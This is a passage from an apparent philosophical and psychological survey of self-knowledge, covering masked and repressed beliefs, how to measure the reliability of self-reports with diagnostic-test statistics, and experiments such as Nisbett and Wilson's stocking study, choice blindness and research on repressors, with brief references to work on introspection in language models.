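Lawlor also warns that because people dislike finding themselves unreasonable, they may invent reasons for a baseless belief or act in ways that create evidence for the belief they would prefer to have. The man in Marcus's example might ring his parents every Sunday and take his devotion as proof that he had a happy childhood.

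### Whether all self-knowledge is interpretation

Lawlor treats self-interpretation as one method among several. Carruthers (2009) argues in *How we know our own minds* that it is how people know their own attitudes in general. He thinks people use a single capacity, which he calls mindreading, to work out both their own thoughts and other people's. He supports this with findings from across the cognitive sciences, including cases of confabulation, in which people sincerely give false explanations of what they did.

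People don't normally notice that they are interpreting themselves. According to the abstract of *Interpretive sensory-access theory and conscious intentions* (2014), Carruthers holds that self-interpretation is swift and unconscious, and uses the same sensory channels as interpreting other people. The evidence can include inner speech and mental images, which nobody else can access. A woman who hears herself think "I'd better take the other bridge" may interpret this as a decision so quickly that she seems to be aware of the decision itself.

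A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Carruthers's book *The Opacity of Mind*, which develops the theory, calls him the heir of the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Ryle wrote in 1949 that people find out about themselves, in principle, in the same ways they find out about others. They may have more evidence about themselves, but this only sometimes gives them an advantage.

If Carruthers is right, an avowal only seems direct. When Marcus's man says he believes his childhood was happy, he is interpreting himself from poor evidence. He hears himself say "I was a happy child", in his head or aloud, and takes the words at face value. The theory therefore predicts that he will miss the repressed belief and that his answer will seem to him to need no evidence.

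A defender of transparency can accept that people sometimes interpret themselves this quickly but deny that they always do. In Byrne's account, a person starts from a premise about the war or the weather and draws a conclusion about her own belief, without having to notice any inner speech. Carruthers would presumably answer that she can recognise her judgement about the war only through some sensory sign of it. Byrne thinks she doesn't have to recognise the judgement, only to make it and then infer from what she judges that she believes it. Confabulation doesn't settle this dispute, because someone who is wrong about why she chose something can still be right about what she believes.

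### Learning from other people

Other people can sometimes see a masked belief more easily than the person who has it. Marcus's man looks away from the evidence because it hurts, but his friends have no such reason to. They may have heard him change the subject many times when his parents came up, while he remembers those conversations, if at all, as being about something else. His sister also knows what their childhood was like, though she may assume too readily that he saw it as she did.

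A therapist knows less of Owen's history than his sister does, but can compare what he says from week to week and has experience of other patients. She might point out that he describes his parents in the same few cheerful phrases every time, and suggest that he believes his childhood was miserable. Lawlor thinks analysts' interpretations are continuous with Owen's reflections on his irritation. In both, someone looks for the belief that would best explain a pattern of reactions.

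If the man accepts the suggestion, he may learn something true about himself and still be unable to avow it. Asked about his parents, he might say, "They were good to me, but apparently I believe they weren't." Gertler says such statements are fairly common in therapy. She grants that they have the form of Moore's paradox and that someone who accepts one isn't ideally rational. But she thinks the speaker can be justified in making one, because he is voicing his present judgement and also reporting a standing belief that conflicts with it. Psychoanalysts usually want the patient to recognise the belief as his own, not just accept it intellectually. A therapist can also help with that by making the thought of his childhood more bearable.

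A therapist's authority can lead a patient to accept a false interpretation as well as a true one. Suppose another patient, Martin, had an ordinary childhood and has repressed nothing. He changes the subject when his parents come up because family talk bores him, and he is unhappy because his job is going badly. His therapist suggests that he believes his childhood was miserable. Martin assumes she knows what she is talking about, so he searches his memory for anything that fits and finds an evening when his father shouted at him. She asks whether his father often frightened him. Frise's review of memory research suggests that people can incorporate details from a leading question into their memories, so Martin may soon "remember" several such evenings.

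If Martin protests, his therapist may take his protest as a further sign of repression, and then almost nothing he says can count against her interpretation. He begins to feel tense before family visits and cancels a few of them. The therapist can point to this as evidence of the hidden belief, although her suggestion caused it. Finally, Martin asks himself whether his childhood was miserable, considers what he now seems to remember, and judges that it was.

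By this stage, Martin is right when he says "I believe that my childhood was miserable." The therapist was wrong that he believed it before he met her, but she has since caused him to believe it. A patient's agreement is therefore weak evidence for an interpretation, even if the patient is sincere and later acts on it. Martin's agreement would be better evidence if the therapist had helped him talk about his parents without suggesting what he might find, and he had arrived at the belief himself.

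### Authority and reach

A person who uses the transparency method speaks with an authority that nobody else has. Only the man in Marcus's example can make up his mind about his childhood, and when he says that it was happy, he commits himself to defending that view or giving it up. But this authority doesn't extend to everything he believes. While he is repressing the belief that his childhood was miserable, his sister could be right about whether he holds it when he is wrong.

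Self-interpretation and other people's interpretations can reveal the man's belief that his childhood was miserable, but they don't give him the same authority about it. If he says "I must believe that it was miserable" because of how he reacts to his parents, a friend with the same evidence could say it about him too. His conclusion also depends on the evidence being sound and on nobody having planted it. On Carruthers's theory, however, the man is interpreting himself even when he says that he believes his childhood was happy. He relies on inner speech for that claim and on his reactions for the claim that he must believe it was miserable, so he has no special authority in either case.

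If therapy lifts the repression, Marcus's man can think about his childhood, judge that it was miserable and say that he believes it, which he couldn't do while the belief was repressed. Martin can do the same after his therapist has misled him. Each man has authority about what he now judges, but neither can find out by this method whether he already believed it before therapy. For that they have to rely on their memories and on what others noticed at the time, and the therapist has already influenced Martin's memories.

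## How to measure the reliability of a self-report

Suppose a researcher asks the man in Marcus's example every month for a year whether he believes his childhood was miserable, and he says no each time. His answers are reliable in the sense that they never vary, but they are all false, because in the example he does believe it.

People who call a self-report reliable may mean that the speaker would give the same answer again, that the answer is true, that it depends on the belief it describes, or that the speaker is better placed than anyone else to give it. A report can have some of these properties and lack others. The philosopher Maja Spener similarly argues that, in the science of consciousness, the charge that introspection is unreliable covers several independent problems.

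### Four kinds of reliability

Repeatability is the easiest to measure, because a researcher only has to ask again. But a changed answer indicates error only if the belief has stayed the same. A voter who says in March that she believes the mayor is honest, and says in June, after his conviction for fraud, that she doesn't, may have reported her belief correctly both times. If Schwitzgebel is right that people like Juliet are in between believing and not believing, their answers might also vary because neither answer is quite true.

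A report is accurate if the speaker has the belief they report, but it can be accurate by luck. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example. *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, a popular book on psychology, says that people often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. A reader might correctly report using this shortcut just because the book says most people do. He would say the same thing even if he were an exception, so his report doesn't depend causally on how he thinks.

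A report can also be true because it creates what it describes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone says silently to himself, "I am saying to myself in silent inner speech, 'haecceities of applesauce'." He is right, but he hasn't detected anything that was already there.

A report depends causally on a state if changing the state would change the report. Comşa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, hold that a language model's self-report counts as introspection only if it depends in this way on the model's internal states. But causal dependence doesn't make a report true. If the man in Marcus's example had really believed that his childhood was happy, he might have said "it was fine, mostly" and changed the subject. He insists that it was happy because he believes it was miserable, so his report depends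 on the belief he denies. His sister could learn something from his insistence, just as a nurse can use a thermometer she knows reads two degrees low.

Privileged access requires an advantage over other people. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person can correctly report a fever, and the report depends on the fever, but anyone else could have read the thermometer. Song and colleagues propose that introspection in AI systems must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

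This standard is comparative, so a person can have privileged access and still often be wrong. Suppose a woman's reports of whether she still believes a friend will repay her are right only six times in ten. If an observer with the same outward evidence would be right five times in ten, she has an advantage, but her reports are still too unreliable to depend on.

### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

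Accuracy can mean several things, which doctors distinguish when they assess a diagnostic test. Their measures also apply to answers to the question "Do you believe that p?"

- **Sensitivity** is the share of believers who report the belief.
- **Specificity** is the share of non-believers who deny it.
- **The predictive value of "yes"** is the share of "yes" answers that are true.

A test can do well on one measure and badly on another. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) discusses a blood-based test for prostate cancer given to 2,162 men. The test was positive for 489 of the 499 men with significant cancer, so its sensitivity was 98%. But it was also positive for 1,400 of the 1,663 men without significant cancer, so its specificity was 16%. Only 26% of the men who tested positive had significant cancer.

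Suppose 1,000 people answer the question "Do you believe that your childhood was miserable?" (All the figures are invented.) Of these, 100 have the belief, and in 30 of them it is masked. Of the believers with access to their belief, 95% answer "yes", compared with 5% of those whose belief is masked and 2% of the non-believers. The table gives the numbers to expect on average, so some of them are fractions.

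| | People | Say "yes" | Say "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believers with access | 70 | 66.5 | 3.5 |
| Believers whose belief is masked | 30 | 1.5 | 28.5 |
| Non-believers | 900 | 18 | 882 |
| Total | 1,000 | 86 | 914 |

The 68 believers who say "yes" and the 882 non-believers who say "no" are right, so overall accuracy is 95%. Sensitivity is 68%, since 68 of the 100 believers report the belief, and specificity is 98%, since 882 of the 900 non-believers say "no". The predictive value of "yes" is about 79%, since 68 of the 86 "yes" answers are correct.

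These would be respectable results for a questionnaire. Yet only 5% of the people with a masked belief report it correctly.

### How a good average hides the failure

Overall accuracy is high mainly because most people don't have the belief and say so. If all 1,000 people said "no", 90% of the answers would be correct, even though nobody would have reported the belief.

Overall accuracy also barely depends on how the masked believers answer. If none of them said "yes", it would fall from 95% to 94.85%. If repression made no difference and 95% of them said "yes", it would rise to 97.7%. A researcher who knew only the overall figure could easily overlook this difference of less than three percentage points, even though accuracy among the masked believers would differ by 95 points.

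The same problem occurs in computer systems that read medical images. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro, 2019) describes how a system's average score can hide poor results on a kind of case that nobody has labelled separately. It reports performance differences of up to 20% on medically important subgroups. A hospital can have someone go back through the images and label the subgroup, but people with masked beliefs are much harder to label because they answer just as most non-believers do.

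The average can also mislead if researchers choose easy cases. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) point out in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* that a pregnancy test would seem to perform better at an antenatal clinic than in the wider community, where some women are in the very early stages of pregnancy. Tests misclassify borderline cases most often, and the clinic sees few of them. A study of self-reports that asked only about the weather and capital cities would include almost no masked beliefs. Its measured sensitivity might well be close to the 95% for believers with access, but researchers could infer very little from it about self-reports on painful childhoods.

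The reliability of an answer also depends on how common the masked belief is among the people asked. Among the 1,000 people, a "no" is true about 96% of the time. But a therapist might ask the question only of clients who seem distressed whenever their parents come up. Suppose 60 people fit that description, half of whom have the masked belief, and they answer at the same rates as before. About 58 of them will sincerely say "no", and nearly half of those answers will be false.

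The rarer the belief, the less likely a "yes" is to come from someone who holds it. If only 10 of the 1,000 people had the belief, with the same share masked and the same rates of answering, about three quarters of the "yes" answers would come from non-believers. A questioner therefore can't apply one group's predictive value to another without knowing roughly how common the belief is in each.

### The criterion problem

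In the example, we stipulated what each person believes. A real researcher would have to find this out, and she can't use the answers to do it, because they are what she is checking. She needs another measure of belief to compare the answers with, and that measure may be wrong too.

Monaghan and colleagues assume for simplicity that a biopsy always shows correctly whether a man has significant cancer. No comparable test exists for belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers don't generally think any workable measure of people's attitudes overrides what those people say about their own attitudes. Even psychologists who argue that people don't know why they hold their attitudes have often relied on self-reports to find out what those attitudes are. Medicine has a few similar cases. *Using a Web-Based Application to Define the Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests* gives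 the example of latent tuberculosis infection, which has no gold standard test.

A faulty criterion can make self-reports look less reliable than they are. Suppose the researcher judges what the 1,000 people believe from their conduct. Her method identifies 80% of the believers, whether or not their belief is masked, but also counts 10% of the non-believers as believers. She will count 170 people as believers, more than half of them wrongly. If her errors are unrelated to the errors in the self-reports, only about 56 of the 170 will say "yes". She will estimate the reports' sensitivity at 33%, when it is actually 68%.

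A faulty criterion can also make unreliable reports look reliable. Suppose she checks the answers against a long, friendly interview that identifies every believer with access but misses everyone whose belief is masked. She will count 70 believers, of whom 66.5 said "yes", and report a sensitivity of 95%. She will also count the 30 masked believers as non-believers, so she will score nearly all their false denials as correct.

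Statisticians can sometimes correct for a faulty criterion. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* describes three methods that apply when researchers already know how often the criterion is wrong and when its errors are independent of the test's errors. Neither condition is likely to hold for repressed beliefs. Nobody knows how often conduct or an interview reveals them, and whatever keeps a person from reporting such a belief on a questionnaire will probably also keep them from reporting it in an interview.

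### Comparing reports with conduct

Researchers can check self-reports in several ways, even when people cannot fully access their beliefs. One is to see whether people act on the beliefs they report. Someone who says she believes the bridge is closed should take another route. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) compares the preferences that a language model reports with those that its choices reveal.

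Behavior has many causes besides belief. The father who locks up his wallet may think his son is stealing, or he may be worried about burglars. To tell which, a researcher has to make assumptions about the father's other beliefs and desires. Philosophers also disagree about what behavior shows. Hunter would count Juliet's treatment of her black students as proof that her report is false, but an intellectualist wouldn't.

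Tests of reactions that people can't easily control also have problems. The best known of these tests, the Implicit Association Test, measures how quickly people pair, for example, dark-skinned faces with pleasant words. According to the encyclopedia, critics say the test often gives the same person different scores on different occasions, predicts behaviour poorly and agrees only weakly with other measures of racism.

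Even a perfect match between a person's report and behaviour wouldn't show that the report depends on the belief. Atkinson and colleagues point out that an accurate description of behaviour need not come from the process that produces the behaviour. For example, someone who learned about his mental shortcut from a book would pass a test that compares his report with his behaviour.

### Comparing the speaker with an observer

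A researcher can test for privileged access by giving an observer outward evidence about a speaker and asking what the speaker believes. If the speaker is right more often than the observer, she may have a way of knowing that the observer lacks. Song and colleagues use this approach to test whether language models judge one of their own settings better than other models can.

When a self-report is compared with an observer's judgment, the result depends heavily on who the observer is. Most people would judge their own beliefs more accurately than a stranger would, but not necessarily by looking inward. The psychologist Daryl Bem argued in 1972 that when people know their own attitudes best, it is mainly because they have seen more of their own behaviour. A woman's husband of forty years would be a much stricter comparison than a student volunteer, though still an imperfect one, since he hasn't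 heard her inner speech.

The comparison also needs a criterion for deciding who is right, and its average can hide the same failure as before. Suppose the observer judges the 1,000 people from their conduct, with the 80% and 10% rates above. He will judge 89% of them correctly, while their own reports will be right 95% of the time, so the self-reports are more accurate overall. But he will judge 24 of the 30 people with a masked belief correctly, while only one or two of their own reports will be right.

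### Relating confidence to correctness

People often know when they are guessing. If a speaker tends to be right when she is sure and wrong when she hesitates, listeners can give more weight to her confident answers. A researcher can measure this by asking how confident she is in each answer, as a percentage, and checking whether, for instance, answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time.

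This check also needs a criterion of correctness, and it works least well for people who are confidently wrong, as repression would make them. If all 914 people who say "no" were 96% sure of their answer, their confidence would match their accuracy almost exactly, because about 96% of them are right. But the 28 or so whose belief is masked would be just as sure as the rest.

### Planting a belief and asking about it

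A researcher can avoid some of the uncertainty about the criterion by producing the state herself. She might tell half of a group that a new café has failed its hygiene inspection, and later ask everyone whether they believe the café is dirty. She should score the people who weren't told separately, so that she doesn't mistake a habit of saying "yes" for self-knowledge. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) similarly gives a model two scores, one for correctly reporting that nothing was planted and one for correctly reporting the position where something was planted.

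People's answers can change with what an experimenter tells them even if they aren't reporting a new belief. A participant might say "yes" because he remembers being told that the café was dirty, though he never believed it. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* calls this problem "causal bypassing", where an intervention produces both the state and a correct report of it, but the report doesn't depend on the state. The post recommends interventions that could plausibly produce the right answer only through the state itself. It suggests that Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, may have found one for language models, but qualifies that claim in response to a reader's objection.

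The researcher also has to know that she succeeded in planting the belief. She could check whether people avoid the café, but then she is relying on behavior again, and some people may avoid it because they dislike coffee.

Planted beliefs also differ from the beliefs that raise the most doubt. Participants in the café study would have heard about the inspection that day and would have no painful reason to avoid thinking about it, so they would resemble the 70 believers with access much more than the 30 whose belief is masked.

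## Experiments on people's reports of their own minds

Most experiments on self-reports ask people why they did something, because an experimenter can control what influences a choice much more easily than what someone believes. Critics of self-reports often cite the results as evidence that people don't know their own minds. Whether the results apply to beliefs depends on what the participants got wrong.

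### Stockings, detergent and spilled coffee

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes the most famous of these experiments, in which 52 shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nearly all of them denied that position had affected their choice.

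In another experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon". When they later had to name a detergent, they were more likely to say "Tide" than students who hadn't seen the pairs. Across eight such pairs, the frequency of the target answers rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

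People also report being influenced by things that had no effect on them. In one experiment, 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken woman accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the passage, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had added to the impact.

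The experiment with the job applicant who spilled coffee allows a more precise comparison. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows varied five facts about the applicant, including the coffee and her academic record, so they could calculate how much each fact affected participants' ratings of her. They compared these effects with the participants' own estimates, and with guesses from observers who hadn't read the application. The table gives the correlations. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, 0 means no relation, and a negative correlation means that higher estimates tended to go with lower effects.

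| What participants rated | Their estimates against the real effects | Their estimates against observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Participants were very accurate about intelligence, but so were the observers, whose guesses correlated at 0.98 with the real effects. This fits Nisbett and Wilson's view that people explain their own choices with everyday theories, since it is common knowledge that a superb academic record makes someone seem intelligent. They proposed counting a report as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

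They also acknowledged weaknesses in their studies. Some shoppers may have denied the influence of position to avoid looking silly, and in several experiments another factor could have mattered more than the one the researchers varied. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that several of the studies used inappropriate statistical tests. They reanalysed the coffee experiment and found clear evidence that participants had some access to how they had made their judgements.

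### What the shoppers got wrong

Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, argue that the shoppers may have explained their choices correctly. Most people looked at the stockings one pair at a time, from left to right. If a shopper preferred each new pair unless it seemed worse than the one before, she would end up with the right-most pair, but she would have chosen it by comparing quality, as she said. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that person's choice.

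*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a related objection, that sceptics confuse what causes a mental process with the process itself. A shopper might know through introspection how she decided without knowing what led her to decide that way.

Neither objection shows that the shoppers had good insight, because nobody asked them whether they had compared the pairs in this way. But even if their explanations were wrong, they could still have been right about which pair they thought was best.

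Newell and Shanks go further and find little convincing evidence of unconscious influences in the research on decisions they review. Sher and Winkielman (2014) accept that such evidence is only as good as the measure of awareness, but think the review understates the evidence. They argue that people are likely to use some information they can't report, given how the mind is organised.

### People who know how they chose

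Recent experiments have tested people's self-reports more fairly. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked people to make 100 choices, each between two rental homes that differed on nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then said how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers worked out the actual weights from the choices. For instance, if someone kept choosing the larger home despite its worse kitchen, size evidently mattered more to them than kitchen quality.

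The correlation between each person's reported and actual weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in a study of choices between real films. Some people had a perfect correlation because they had considered only one attribute and said so, but without them the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Participants were less accurate about whether they had used particular shortcuts, such as basing a choice on a single attribute. Between 35% and 47% described their method entirely correctly, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

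Morris and colleagues then showed each participant's choices to an observer, and paid the observers according to how accurately they described the participant's weights and method. The observers' average correlations were lower than the participants' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. This contradicts Nisbett and Wilson's claim that observers generally do just as well, and is good evidence that the participants had privileged access to how they had chosen. But the observers' average correlation for homes was still about 0.63, so a participant could have learned a lot about how she chose just by watching her own choices.

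A participant may also have known things about herself that the observer didn't, such as how much she once hated living on a noisy street. The researchers partly checked for this by testing whether observers did better when they were demographically similar to the participant. They didn't, but the participant could still have used knowledge that was more personal.

The results surprised specialists. The researchers described the study of homes to 147 decision scientists, who on average predicted a correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted more.

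The two sets of experiments tested different kinds of influence. Position on a table can cause a choice without being a reason for it, while the size of a home is something a person might consider when choosing. People seem to be quite good at reporting the considerations they weighed, at least when they know in advance to pay attention to how they choose, as in these studies. They are much worse at noticing influences they wouldn't regard as reasons.

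### Fear of snakes and forgotten opinions

Some of the older studies that Nisbett and Wilson review concern people's reports of their own states. In 1967, Stuart Valins and Alice Ray showed slides to people who were afraid of snakes and occasionally gave them electric shocks. The participants heard what they thought was their own heartbeat, which sped up before the shocks but not when they saw slides of snakes. Afterwards they went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew the sounds weren't their heartbeats, but they didn't report less fear.

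Nisbett and Wilson take this to mean that the participants had become less afraid without being able to report it. But the participants may have been just as afraid as before and more willing to approach the snake. In most comparable studies, behaviour changed without a matching change in self-reports. When Nisbett and Wilson asked the investigators how closely the two were related, only three still had the data, and all three found a correlation close to zero. This is a more serious challenge to self-reports than the stocking experiment, but it depends on the assumption that the behaviour reveals the feeling.

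Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell (1970) tested people's memory of their own opinions. They had students write essays against their own views, while making them feel they had freely chosen to do so. The students' opinions moved towards what they had written. When the researchers asked what they had thought a week earlier, the students said they had held their new opinion all along. Students whose opinions hadn't been changed remembered their earlier answers accurately.

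The students could report their present opinions, but not the ones they had given up. Similarly, people who say after therapy that they always believed their childhood was miserable may have changed their minds recently without noticing. The theory behind these experiments is that people change their opinions to relieve the discomfort of having acted against them. *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance* has since questioned whether getting people to argue against their own views provides robust evidence for this theory.

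### Defending a choice one didn't make

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes how the experimenters sometimes handed back the chosen photograph and sometimes secretly handed back the other one, then asked participants to explain their choice. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. A man who had picked a dark-haired woman might look at the wrong photograph and say he had chosen it because he preferred blondes. Johansson and Hall called this "choice blindness". The researchers later asked participants whether they would notice such a swap, and 84% said they would.

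The man's explanation can't be an accurate account of why he chose the photograph, because he never chose it. But he may have been telling the truth about what he liked in the face in front of him. A slight preference between two strangers is also easy to lose track of, so the experiment provides little evidence about settled beliefs.

The researchers then tested moral and political opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) gave people a paper survey about moral principles and topical dilemmas. After people had rated the statements, a conjuring trick reversed two of them, so their ratings now expressed the opposite view. Participants missed most of the reversals, and 69% missed at least one of the two. Many then argued clearly and coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

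For *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) surveyed voters during a close Swedish election about issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. They secretly changed some answers so that each voter's completed survey favored the opposing coalition. The voters detected no more than 22% of the changed answers, and 92% of them accepted the altered overall score as their own. Almost half were then willing to consider voting for the other coalition.

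These results could mean that many people have no firm opinion on the issues. They could also mean that people trust a form in their own handwriting more than their memory. Or people might really change their minds while defending the altered answer. *Self-delivered misinformation* provides support for the change lasting beyond the conversation. When participants failed to notice an altered answer, they moved towards the altered version in a later memory questionnaire 68% of the time. They changed only 19% of the answers that the researchers had left alone.

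A study in Argentina suggests that people can miss a change to their answers and still be affected by it. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, found that people were less confident about altered answers than about unaltered ones, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration. Unlike the Swedish researchers, they found no change in how people intended to vote. They call the drop in confidence "unconscious detection of self-deception", a confusing name because the experimenters did the deceiving. The drop may only show that it is harder to argue for a view one has never considered. But we would also expect it if the original opinion remained and had some influence on how people felt about the answer.

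*Depolarizing American voters* found that false feedback about their survey answers could make both Democrats and Republicans see themselves as more open to the other party's candidate. It explains this by self-interpretation, in which people look at the answers they appear to have given and infer why they answered that way. This fits Carruthers's theory but doesn't prove it.

Choice blindness is therefore weak evidence that people misreport their beliefs when first asked. The experiments rely on those first answers being genuine, since otherwise there would be nothing to reverse. They do show how easily a false record can change later answers. Martin was in a similar position after his therapist persuaded him that his childhood was miserable.

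### Predicting one's own implicit attitudes

Adam Hahn and colleagues (2014) came closer to testing reports of attitudes that people may not be able to access. Participants predicted their results on five implicit association tests before taking them. The tests compared attitudes towards, for example, black and white people, or children and adults. For each participant, the researchers correlated the five predictions with the five scores. The average correlation was above 0.5, much higher than the correlation between these tests and people's ordinary statements about how warmly they felt towards each group. The accuracy of the predictions hardly depended on how much experience participants had with the tests beforehand.

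A participant's predictions could correlate well with their actual scores without any introspection. For instance, most people's scores might favour white people over black people more strongly than they favour children over adults, and anyone who knew such patterns could put their own five scores in roughly the right order. Hahn and colleagues therefore asked participants to predict other people's scores too, and found that participants' predictions about themselves contained information that their predictions about others didn't.

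In 2023, Adam Morris and Benedek Kurdi extended this work with eight studies of about 8,000 people and a much wider range of topics. Participants predicted their own implicit scores far better than observers who knew only their age, sex and other demographic details. But accuracy varied widely between people and topics, and some of that accuracy came from inference. Participants' predictions were more closely related to their stated attitudes than to their implicit scores. Morris and Kurdi concluded that people probably use both introspection and inference.

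It is still unclear what accurate predictions show. If Krickel is right that people usually overlook these gut reactions, looking at pictures of the groups before predicting may have made participants notice theirs for the first time. Accurate predictions also show only that people know an attitude's content. Toribio points out that knowing the content is necessary, but not enough, for knowing where the attitude came from or how it affects one's thinking. A teacher could correctly predict that a test would show a bias and still not realise that it affected her marking.

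People might be able to introspect their implicit attitudes but not their repressed beliefs. Most people would rather not be biased, so they have some motive to ignore their own biases. But the participants could all think about the groups and look at the pictures, whereas Marcus's man avoids thinking about his childhood at all. Also, if implicit attitudes are only feelings or associations, the tests don't measure beliefs.

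### Calm reports and racing hearts

Daniel Weinberger, Gary Schwartz and Richard Davidson (1979) divided 40 male students into groups using two questionnaires, one about anxiety and one about how far people present themselves in an unrealistically good light. They called students who reported little anxiety but scored high on the second questionnaire "repressors". The students then completed phrases, some with sexual or aggressive content, while the researchers measured their heart rate, sweating and muscle tension. The repressors said they were less anxious than students who scored low on both questionnaires, but their physical responses and hesitant answers showed more stress. On some measures, their stress matched or exceeded that of students who described themselves as anxious.

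Effort or annoyance can also raise the heart rate, so a bodily reaction isn't necessarily a sign of anxiety. The repressors might also have known they were anxious and hidden it. Nazanin Derakshan and Michael Eysenck tested the second possibility in 1999 by leading people to think that the experimenters' equipment could detect dishonest answers. The repressors still reported low anxiety. They seemed to believe what they said, although anyone who doubted the equipment could have kept pretending.

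Other studies asked repressors about their childhoods. Penelope Davis and Gary Schwartz (1987) found that repressors recalled fewer unhappy memories than other people did, but they may just have been happier. Lynn Myers and Chris Brewin (1994) also found that repressors recalled fewer unhappy memories, but in detailed interviews the repressors described their fathers as more hostile or indifferent than other participants did. If the interviews are accurate, repressors are slow to bring unhappy experiences to mind but can report them when asked specific questions. Their access to these memories is reduced, but much less than in Marcus's example of repression.

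Wilson and Dunn (2004), in *Self-Knowledge*, list what an experiment would have to establish to demonstrate repression:

1. The person is motivated to keep something out of awareness.
2. The attempt to do so is itself unconscious.
3. The attempt succeeds.
4. What the person has kept out remains in memory and still influences them.
5. The person can become aware of it once the repression ends.

The research on repressors gives some support to the first four. Repressors' answers to the second questionnaire suggest a motive, they seem sincere, they report little anxiety, and their bodies react. But we can't tell from a racing heart which belief or memory, if any, is behind it, and nobody removed the supposed repression to see what would come back.

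Wilson and Dunn found suggestive evidence for the second condition and evidence for each of the others, but no single study that met them all. In an experiment by Neil Macrae and colleagues (1994), students who had to avoid stereotypes while writing about a skinhead wrote less stereotyped passages. Afterwards, they recognised words related to the stereotype faster than other students did, and kept a greater distance from a skinhead. When they no longer had to avoid stereotypes, they wrote highly stereotyped passages about another skinhead. The students could push thoughts away, be influenced by them and then recover them, but they knew throughout what they were trying to avoid.

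The closest real cases are adults who recover memories of childhood abuse, some of which independent evidence has confirmed. Wilson and Dunn cite Jonathan Schooler's warning that these people may have remembered the events all along, only later come to see them as abuse, and then mistaken this new understanding for a recovered memory. If so, they would have acquired a new belief as adults rather than uncovered an old one.

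### What friends know better

Simine Vazire (2010) had 165 students rate their own personalities, and collected ratings of them from friends and from strangers they had just met. She then checked the ratings against how the students behaved in the laboratory, for example in intelligence tests, group discussions and a stressful public speech.

The students were the best judges of their own anxiety, but their friends were better judges of their intelligence and creativity. Everyone, including the strangers, judged the students' talkativeness and dominance about equally well. Vazire's explanation is that people have more information about their own feelings than anyone else does, but lose this advantage when a trait matters to their self-esteem. Everyone could judge talkativeness about equally well because it is easy to see and matters little to people's self-esteem.

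These reports are about traits, not beliefs, but they bear on whom to ask. A belief such as "my childhood was miserable" is private, which is a reason to ask the man himself, but it is also painful, which is a reason to ask his sister or friends. Vazire's study didn't include anything quite like it.

Her result for anxiety is compatible with Weinberger's, because people can be the best judges of their own anxiety on average even if repressors badly underestimate theirs.

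### Confidence, and monkeys that decline a test

People's confidence can be useful even when their answers are often wrong. To measure this, a researcher can repeatedly pick one correct and one incorrect answer at random and check which the person was more confident about. If it is always the correct one, the person can tell perfectly when they are right. If it is the correct one only half the time, their confidence is no better than chance at identifying correct answers. This measure ignores whether the person is too confident overall. A student who says he is 95% sure of every correct answer and 90% sure of every incorrect one gets a perfect score, even though he is badly overconfident about his mistakes.

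On an easy test, people's confidence looks more accurate than it is, because almost every confident answer is right. To avoid this, Stephen Fleming and colleagues (2010) asked 32 people to spot a slightly brighter pattern and adjusted the difficulty until everyone was right about 71% of the time. Participants still differed considerably in how well their confidence separated correct from incorrect answers, so two people can be equally good at a task while one is much worse at knowing when they are right.

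Confidence can be expressed without words. Robert Hampton (2001) trained two rhesus monkeys to look at a picture and, after a delay, pick it out from four. Before seeing the four pictures, a monkey could usually choose whether to take the test, but on some trials it had no choice. It received a peanut for a correct answer, or a guaranteed but less appealing food pellet for declining the test.

Both monkeys did better on tests they had chosen to take than on those they had to take, so they tended to decline when they would have failed. They also declined more often when Hampton hadn't shown them a picture at all, so they probably weren't just responding to the length of the delay or to how difficult the four pictures looked. They may have detected a weak memory only indirectly, through some other sign such as their own restlessness. Either way, Hampton could learn something about what a monkey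 remembered from its choice.

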